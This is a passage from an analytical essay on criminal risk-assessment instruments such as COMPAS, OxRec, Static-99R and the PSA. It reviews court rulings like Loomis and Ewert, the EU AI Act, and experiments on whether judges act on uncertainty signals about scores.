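In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin describes what such an assessment contains. Three bars show the risk of pretrial reoffending, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. A list of 21 questions and answers covers the person's criminal history. Loomis's list included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. A separate part covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction.

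Loomis scored high on all three risk measures. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

A bar at eight out of ten marks a position on a scale, not an 80% chance of rearrest, so the judge isn't given a probability that could come with an uncertainty range. The list of answers lets a defendant correct wrong facts, but it doesn't show how many people in the data had similar answers. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

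### The Loomis warnings

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its formula was secret, it described groups instead of him, and it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

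The court also ordered a written warning in every background report that includes a COMPAS assessment. It has to make these points:

- The developer treats the formula as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how the program weighs the facts.
- The scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
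- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it on people in Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- The developer built COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Only the point about the national sample directly concerns data that are scarce or come from elsewhere, and it describes applicability uncertainty. The point about groups would be just as true of an instrument trained on a million local cases.

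The Supreme Court of Wisconsin expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but that is hard to do without knowing the likely size and direction of the errors. A judge could infer little about either from the research the court reviewed. New York had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found it reliable, although the COMPAS violence scale fell short of the usual standard.

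The warnings are also the same for everyone. A defendant with 1,000 similar cases in the data and a defendant with ten would get identical text, because a general warning depends only on the instrument. A case-specific signal depends on the person, so the judge would see that the first defendant had 1,000 similar cases and the second had ten. Entering another defendant's facts and checking whether the text changes shows which kind a report uses.

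A general warning can still be useful. If nobody has tested COMPAS in Wisconsin, judges have a reason to be more careful with every score. But they can't use that reason to decide which scores deserve the most caution. The court wanted the text updated as research appeared, for example after a Wisconsin study, but the updated text would again be the same for A and B. (Whether such warnings affect sentences at all is a separate question, which researchers have studied experimentally.)

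Wisconsin's corrections department came closer to a case-specific approach. It told staff to expect to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the instrument does not account for, and to override it when appropriate. The court expected judges to use similar discretion. But staff and judges have to identify those cases themselves, and nobody may have recorded the unusual fact.

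In her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges who consider risk assessment tools to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That would let an appeal court see how a judge had used a score, but it wouldn't give the judge more information about the data behind the score. Loomis lost his appeal. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the COMPAS score little or no weight.

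### A range for missing facts

One instrument, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), can give a range for an individual case. Fazel, Chang and colleagues built it from the records of 47,326 people released from Swedish prisons (*The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, 2016). Their free online calculator estimates the probability of a violent offence within one and two years of release, and labels the person low, medium or high risk. If some facts are missing, it reports the lowest and highest estimates that those facts could produce.

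Suppose the only missing fact about a man is whether he has a drug problem. In OxRec's published formula for reoffending of any kind, a drug problem has a weight of 0.571, which multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or about 1.77. If his two-year risk would be 20% without a drug problem, his risk with one is

$$1-(1-0.20)^{1.77}\approx 0.33$$

so the range is 20–33%. This shows the judge that finding out about the man's drug use could change the estimate by 13 points.

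But the range doesn't show how much data supports either figure. Once someone fills in the missing answer, it shrinks to a single number, however few similar people the data contain. B, whose record is complete, would get no range. The range also leaves out sampling and model uncertainty, as well as any fact that OxRec doesn't ask about.

When Fazel and colleagues tested OxRec on 10,226 people from other parts of Sweden, for example, it put 18 at a one-year risk of about 50% and overestimated their risk. The calculator would still show a plain 50% for a person with a complete record and the same score. The researchers also said that OxRec's use might need to be restricted for some groups, including minors, minorities and people convicted of homicide (only 1% of the released prisoners). The calculator's range does not widen for any of these groups.

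The range also does not account for using the tool in another country. In Sweden, an estimated 11% of released prisoners committed a new violent offence within one year and 18% within two. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested OxRec on 1,770 people, of whom 31% reoffended within one year and 43% within two. Differences in who was included or how offences were counted may explain part of the gap. But a formula fitted to the Swedish rates could still be far off in England, even for someone whose answers are all known.

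### OxRec in Dutch courts

The three Dutch probation organisations began using OxRec in 2018. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the judge, the prosecutor and the defendant all receive the results in an appendix to the probation report. The results are percentages for general and violent reoffending within one and two years, plus a risk category. For general reoffending within two years, below 30% is low, 30–49% is medium and 50% or more is high. The entry lists no interval among the results. The man whose drug use is unknown would be low-risk at one end of his range and medium-risk at the other.

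The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found in a 2025 investigation, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), that the Dutch version also replaced two of the original facts with fixed values. The first is migration background. Because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one, the software gives every Dutch defendant 30.75% of the weight for it. For the second, the software assumes that no defendant has a severe mental illness, such as psychosis. Probation officers cannot enter such an illness even when they know about it, so people who have one get an estimate that is too low. The online calculator shows a range when a fact is unknown, but Dutch courts see a single percentage.

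The Inspectorate found other problems that no interval calculated from the formula would reveal:

- The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison, and had entered the wrong weight for drug problems.
- Eleven of the 13 remaining facts had different definitions from those in the Swedish data. In the Netherlands, for example, voluntary work and caring for children count as employment.
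- In an earlier Dutch test, OxRec ranked people less accurately than in Sweden, giving the higher risk to the one who reoffended in 68% of pairs instead of 75%.

The Inspectorate ran simulations of every possible combination of answers. For general reoffending, about 21% of the results fell into the wrong risk category, and most of those were too low. The Inspectorate did not investigate how much this affected probation advice or sentences.

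Probation officers are supposed to compare OxRec's estimate with their own and explain any disagreement. But the Inspectorate found that their training did not explain OxRec well enough for them to judge when a result was less reliable. An internal podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. According to the Algorithm Register, training covers the limits of group averages, including that a low risk doesn't guarantee that someone won't reoffend, but this is another general warning. The probation organisations have since paused their use of OxRec and plan to resume after making the improvements.

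### *Ewert v. Canada*

The Dutch organisations at least tested OxRec on Dutch data before they used it. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, complained that the prison service had never done such a test for Indigenous prisoners. He challenged five instruments, including the VRAG and Static-99, because their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had used results from some of them in decisions about his security level, possible parole and requests for escorted leave.

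Stephen Hart and Marnie Rice, opponents in the dispute over margins of error, both testified. Hart appeared for Ewert, and Rice, one of the VRAG's developers, appeared for the government. Rice said the instruments were valid for Indigenous prisoners. Hart thought they probably worked differently for Indigenous prisoners to some degree, but he couldn't say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or profound. The trial judge preferred Hart's evidence.

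The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the instruments were likely to give false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court, by seven votes to two, held that he didn't have to show this. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known about the concerns since 2000 and could have researched them, but had not. The two dissenting judges thought the law required only accurate records of the scores, not proof that the instruments worked.

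Ewert lost his constitutional claims because, without the missing research, he could not show that the instruments overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, or that using them had no rational connection to the government's aims.

The court declared that the service had broken the law but did not ban the instruments. According to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), this meant in practice that the service had to check them for cultural bias or stop using them. Defendants have also relied on the ruling in other cases. In *R. v. Gracie*, a 2019 Ontario appeal quoted on a page of legal questions and answers from Alexi, the appellant used the ruling to attack the experts' risk assessments.

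*Ewert* goes further than *Loomis* because it requires an agency to investigate a gap in the data, not just mention it. But a validation study measures how well a tool works on average for a group. A study could find that Static-99 works well for Indigenous prisoners overall and still have almost no data on people like a 62-year-old Métis man with an unusual record.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

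The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, and systems that help judicial authorities to interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Three articles bear on uncertainty:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups.
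- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard it when necessary.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions must state the accuracy figures.

None of these articles expressly requires an interval, a count of similar cases or a notice that a case is unusual. A developer could put all the information that Article 13 requires into a manual, which would be the same for every defendant. Article 14 is a better basis for arguing for case-specific signals, because an official can hardly know when to disregard an estimate without knowing which estimates rest on little relevant data. This is an interpretation of the article, however.

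An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start of these duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Public authorities have longer for systems they already use. The Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system and says it must comply by 2030. It found that the probation organisations had not yet taken any steps to do so.

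### When one side supplies the uncertainty

Static-99R leaves much more to the expert who reports it. The expert can present the same score as a reoffending rate, a percentile or a comparison with the typical offender. The expert also has to choose which of four comparison samples the person most resembles. For a score of 6, the reoffending rate is more than twice as high in high-risk samples as in routine ones.

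In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (2015), Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues asked 109 experts who assess people for confinement as sexually violent predators how they report Static-99R scores. The experts' answers differed according to which side they usually worked for.

| | Mostly for the defence | Mostly for the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison sample | More likely to use routine samples | More likely to use high-risk samples |
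| Period | More likely to give 5-year rates | More likely to give 10-year rates |
| Uncertainty | More likely to report confidence intervals and classification accuracy | Less likely to report them |

Experts employed by state agencies answered more like those who worked for the prosecution. They were also more likely than the other experts to say that choosing a comparison sample was at least somewhat difficult.

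The survey recorded what experts said they did, not what they wrote in their reports. It also can't show why they differed. The court gets the same lopsided information whether working for one side changes an expert's habits or lawyers hire experts whose habits already suit them, two possibilities raised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*.

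Suppose a defence expert reports A's risk as 30%, with its interval of 27–33%, while a prosecution expert reports B's as 30% with no interval. The judge is warned of uncertainty in the well-supported case but not in the poorly supported one. Whether the judge sees an interval depends on which side called the expert rather than on how much data there is. A judge who notices this may start to treat intervals as a defence tactic and discount B's interval when an expert does report it.

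The incentives would reverse at a parole hearing where the prisoner has to prove he is safe, because the state would have a reason to stress how little data there is.

Chevalier and colleagues recommend that experts always report confidence intervals. They accept that intervals may confuse some decision-makers, but think acknowledging the error in the estimate matters more. For Static-99R, the interval would still depend on which sample the expert chose, so the report would also have to show the rates from the other plausible samples. If the standard report included all this, neither side could leave it out, and a defendant who couldn't afford an expert would have it too.

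## Do judges use signals of uncertainty?

A standard report that always gave intervals would help defendants only if judges took the intervals into account. No study has turned up in which researchers showed judges how much data lay behind one defendant's prediction and recorded what they then decided. The closest experiments differ in who took part, what participants saw or what they had to decide.

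| Who took part | What researchers varied | Task | Distance from the missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 878 lay people with jury experience | The *Loomis* warnings | Bail in past cases | Not judges, and the warnings were general |
| 225 people recruited online | A COMPAS score and a warning about race | Predictions about past defendants | Not judges, and the warning was not about data |
| 200 court practitioners, including 24 judges | The amount of detail about a score | Risk estimates and sentences in six cases | The detail was not about uncertainty |
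| Eight judges | A note on how the advice would change if one fact changed | Release of invented defendants | Specific to the case, but not about the amount of data |
| Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin | Whether they received a score at all | Real bail decisions | No signal of uncertainty |

### Testing the *Loomis* warnings

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ordered written warnings about COMPAS without citing any test of how they would affect readers. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, ran such a test with 878 Americans who had jury experience. The participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

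The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the likelihood of reoffending, but not whether they granted bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the experiment to see whether the result depended on its details. It stayed essentially the same when they:

- put the warnings into plain language
- added that machine predictions are not very accurate
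- let participants see the prediction before making any decision of their own
- included more violent crimes, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending.

People may have taken the warnings into account even if their decisions barely changed, because most changes in a person's estimate of risk don't change a yes-or-no decision. Suppose someone refuses bail when they think the risk is above 40%, and a warning lowers all their estimates by three percentage points. They still refuse bail to a defendant whose estimated risk falls from 60% to 57%. Their decision changes only for defendants whose risk they would have put between 40% and 43% without the warning. If their estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, that is about three decisions in 100.

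Sticking to a decision can also be the right response when, as with most of the *Loomis* warnings, the doubt has no direction.

Two further variants did affect decisions. Giving participants feedback and paying them for correct answers had a small, only weakly significant effect. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, participants became clearly less likely to follow the advice. But according to *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, this effect was counterproductive, because it was larger when the advice was closer to the truth.

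A general warning can make people reject more correct predictions than wrong ones. Suppose an instrument is right about 65 defendants in 100, and a warning makes people reject 20 of its predictions at random. On average, they would reject 13 correct predictions and 7 wrong ones. The participants who saw the graphical warnings did worse than random at choosing which predictions to reject. A warning attached to B's prediction but not to A's would at least help people choose which one to doubt, if poorly supported predictions are less accurate.

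### Anchoring on the score

Other researchers tested a shorter warning on 225 people recruited online. Everyone read profiles of the same 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. People who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who also saw the COMPAS scores and 53.5% for those who saw the scores with the warning. The differences between the three groups could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right for 65.0% of the defendants.

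The disclaimer repeated only the *Loomis* warning about minority offenders and contained nothing about scarce data. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the disclaimer, although 99% had found the instructions clear.

In a second experiment, the researchers lowered every COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised every score by three for the other, within the limits of the scale. People's own ratings of the same defendants' risk then averaged 3.9 out of 10 in the first group and 6.0 in the second.

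Psychologists call this anchoring, and it also affects people with legal training. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals rolled a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average sentence of five months, and those who rolled a high number gave an average of eight.

Anchoring is a problem for any warning shown beside the number it qualifies. A judge who has read that B's risk is 30% may stay anchored to that figure even after reading that it is based on ten cases.

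It may help if judges form their own view before they see the machine's prediction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment, reports that participants in an earlier bail experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing machine advice (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*). People may stick with whichever estimate comes first, their own or the machine's. But a judge who starts with a firm opinion of B could use the warning as an excuse to keep it.

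### More detail about the score

Before courts began using a new risk score, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission wanted to know how to present it. For *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016) recruited 200 people who worked in the criminal courts of four counties, including 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders and 24 judges.

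Each participant read one-page summaries of six real cases and estimated the chance that each offender would be arrested within three years of release. They then saw the offender's score and the rearrest rate for every possible score, and gave a second estimate. Some saw only the total score, some saw the points for each factor that applied to the offender, and some saw the points for all eight factors. The rearrest rates appeared in either a graph or a table.

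| Case | Rearrest rate for this score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

Participants changed 45% of their estimates. In the four cases with a statistically significant change, the average estimate moved between 15% and 39% of the way towards the rearrest rate. Practitioners thus gave the score some weight, but stayed closer to their first estimate.

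These figures also suggest how much a warning could achieve. If a warning had made everyone disregard the score and return to their first estimate, the average would have changed by less than four points in five of the six cases. It would have changed substantially only in the second drug case, where practitioners' first estimates were far above the score.

The amount of detail made no significant difference to the estimates. The choice between a graph and a table mattered only in the burglary cases, where the graph led to higher estimates for one offender and lower estimates for the other. Yet participants clearly preferred full details, and ranked graphs above tables. Judges who say they would like to see the number of similar cases may likewise make the same decisions with or without it.

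Ruback and colleagues accept that the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of the extra detail. It included only 24 judges, too few to show whether judges differ from probation officers or lawyers. The extra detail described how the score was put together, so it gave no reason to trust one offender's score less than another's.

They consider four reasons why the scores had so little influence:

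- Participants may not have taken a simulation seriously.
- They may not have understood the scores. Ruback and colleagues think this unlikely, because on average the estimates moved in the right direction.
- They may have trusted their own expertise, or seen these offenders as exceptions to the general pattern.
- They may have thought the score added nothing, because the summaries already contained the facts that went into it.

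The last two reasons matter for a signal of sparse data. A judge who already regards most defendants as exceptions will learn little from a note saying that B is one. But no case file contains the number of people like B in the data, so a judge can't dismiss that number as old information.

### Eight judges and facts that were not true

Judges in one study did get information about how far to trust a particular recommendation. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting judges from two American states while they worked through invented cases based on real ones. All eight already used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The scores are based on nine facts, such as age and earlier failures to appear.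 The PSA also flags defendants with a high risk of violence. Local rules then convert the results into recommended conditions of release.

After each judge decided, the researchers showed the judge a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have altered the recommendation. For example, one more failure to appear might move the recommendation from option A, the least restrictive, to option B. Computer scientists call these counterfactual explanations. If many small changes would alter the recommendation, the judge has a reason to treat it as less firm.

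The judges didn't use the lists that way. At first they thought the changes had really happened, so a hypothetical pending charge made some of them want stricter conditions. Lists that contained changes in both directions confused them. Once they understood that the defendant's record hadn't changed, they ignored the list, because their job was to decide about the person in front of them. One felt even more convinced that the original decision had been right.

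Yacoby and colleagues wondered whether the first four judges had received too little training, so they gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use the lists. Nearly all of these judges could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they still ignored the lists when making decisions.

The researchers blame legal training more than poor statistics. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. With the lists, judges instead had to consider what a formula would do with a different defendant, a question they don't normally face.

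A count of similar cases might work better than the lists because it is specific to the defendant. The data include only ten people comparable to B. But a judge could dismiss the count for much the same reason as the lists, by treating it as a fact about the instrument rather than about B.

Sensitivity is also different from a lack of data. Because A is close to a cutoff, one more missed court date could change the recommendation for A even if the prediction rests on plenty of relevant data.

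One judge could imagine doubting the underlying calculations, and wanting somebody to explain them, if changing a single fact caused a large jump in the recommendation, such as from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring. But the judge's immediate worry was that the original recommendation had been too lenient, so doubt about the instrument favoured stricter treatment of the defendant, which would harm B. This is only one judge's answer to a hypothetical question.

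### How much the scores matter in court

A warning about a score can change a decision only if the score influences it. The eight judges gave mixed accounts of how much the scores influenced them. Most looked mainly at the charge and the criminal record. One said of the PSA's recommendations, "I never look at these", and thought them invalid for domestic violence. Another was instructed to follow the recommendations during a pilot programme. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies judges' outright resistance to a risk assessment instrument.

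One judge followed the recommendation when it was at either end of the scale, and examined the individual facts only when it was in the middle. This could be a bad rule when data are sparse. On the VRAG, for example, the lowest and highest categories contained the fewest people, so a judge who followed this rule would look least closely at the predictions based on the fewest cases.

Judges may describe their own habits inaccurately, so an experiment in real hearings is more informative. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every arrested person, but gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the supporting facts only if the case number ended in an even digit. The early data cover 1,891 people.

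| | No printout (943 people) | Printout (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bond (up to about $1,000) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are almost the same. With this number of cases, the data can't rule out that the printout raised or lowered the share of people released on a signature by about four percentage points. Opposite effects on women and men might also cancel out in the averages. Judges released women on a signature in 84% of cases with a printout and 79% without, and men in 72% with and 74% without. Imai and colleagues call the evidence for such differences suggestive, and the gap for women could easily be due to chance.

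Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the printout followed its recommendation 70% of the time. This figure includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway, so it doesn't measure how often the recommendation persuaded them. Even without a printout, judges tended to set stricter conditions for people with higher scores, because they were responding to many of the same facts.

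In Virginia, scores seem to have had more influence on sentencing. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges departed from the advice in favour of defendants who were married or employed. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice would suggest.

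None of these departures was related to how much data supported the score. A "low confidence" flag would give a judge another reason to depart from the advice, but the judge would still choose which way to depart. Sargeant and colleagues worried that overrides of flagged predictions might rest on prejudice, and the Virginia results somewhat support that concern.

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 studies in 2019 and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment than without it. That would reduce a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial found no such reduction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have so far been modest at most.

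### What judges do with their own judgement

Telling a judge to rely less on a score improves the decision only if the judge's own assessment is better than the score. Judges can see relevant facts that an instrument leaves out, such as convictions abroad. But they also see things that predict little, such as a defendant's manner in court.

In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges often treated high-risk people as safe if the current charge was minor, and low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it kept their general approach and left out some of the noise.

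Other evidence is more favourable to judges. In a later analysis of the Dane County trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations would have produced more mistakes about reoffending than the judges made alone. Judges also differ greatly. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who often overrode an algorithm, and found that some did better than its recommendations. The judges who did better were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

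So B's score might deserve less trust than A's, but the judge's opinion of B might deserve even less. A warning could help B if her judge is good at picking out relevant facts and harm her if the judge isn't. Researchers would miss this difference if they measured only the average effect of a warning.

Judges also make some common statistical mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review includes experiments in which judges or jurors neglected base rates, giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 10% of defendants would commit a violent offence if released. A probation officer who interviews them correctly identifies 80% of this group, but also wrongly picks out 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 defendants, the officer picks out 80 who would offend and 180 who wouldn't. Only 31% of those picked out would offend, but someone who neglects the base rate might say 80%.

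A risk score is a kind of base rate. Judges who take the score seriously have the most need for a signal of how well supported it is. The signal is of little use to judges who already neglect the score in favour of the details of the case.

One judge in the PSA interviews objected that a young defendant with no criminal history had received a score of 2 for new criminal activity instead of the minimum of 1. Yacoby and colleagues think the score was probably higher because young people are more often rearrested. The judge seems to have expected the score to reflect only what this defendant had done. Someone who reads a score that way might take "based on ten cases" to mean ten cases against the defendant, so the report would have to say "ten other people".

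### Why a signal may change so little

Inattention is one explanation. Judges often say that they weigh many factors, but their decisions can follow much simpler rules. When Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton gave judges invented bail cases in 2001, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using machine learning models of individual judges. Small formulas could generally reproduce their decisions, although some judges treated similar defendants very differently. If a judge's decision depends on two or three facts, an extra line about the data may have no effect on it.

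That does not settle the matter, because a formula can predict a decision without describing how the judge reached it. Records of past decisions also cannot show how judges would respond to information they were not given. Inattention does not explain the main result on the *Loomis* warnings either. The participants' estimates and confidence changed, so they must have taken in something.

The yes-or-no form of the decision explains that result better, and would also explain why the same signal affects only some judges. If a warning raises judges' estimates for B from 30% to 36%, a strict judge who detains people above 20% and a lenient one who detains them above 60% will both decide as before. Only a judge whose threshold lies between 30% and 36% will decide differently. But the judges in the PSA interviews could choose among six levels of restriction, and their decisions still didn't change.

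Judges may also respond to doubt in ways that researchers don't record. In Dane County, judges could attach conditions such as monitoring, which Imai and colleagues left out of their analysis for simplicity. A judge who was unsure about B might still release her on a signature but add a weekly check-in, a response that wouldn't appear in a study of bond amounts.

Fear of blame is harder to test. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. One judge in the interviews said that people accused of sexual offences would probably be held on a high bond even if the PSA recommended release.

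Kentucky's experience fits this explanation. Judges there were already receiving a predicted risk for each defendant when the state began adding recommendations in June 2011, and the recommendations had a separate effect on bail decisions. Following an official recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if the release goes wrong, and a risk figure alone provides this less clearly. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, similarly presents risk assessments as a potential solution to judges' anxiety about sentencing. If judges value a score partly for this protection, a note that B's score has little support reduces it and makes detaining her the safer choice for the judge.

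Fear of blame can't fully explain this either. The *Loomis* warnings did not change the decisions of lay people who read them, even though these readers had no reputation to protect and were not deciding about real defendants.

Judges may have no useful way to respond to the doubt. They can't learn what to find out from the *Loomis* warnings, and couldn't from the extra detail about the Pennsylvania score. The national security professionals in Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey did respond to statements about confidence, but they had the option of waiting, which a judge at a first bail hearing may not have.

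The evidence from judges on this point is slight and comes from the same judge who worried about large jumps in the recommendation. That judge could also imagine using the hypothetical changes to decide what to ask. If the advice depended heavily on an old failure to appear, the judge would ask the lawyers about that failure and might discount it if the defendant had since been through treatment. The judge added that this would work only in a courtroom, where the lawyers could answer, and not when deciding on paper.
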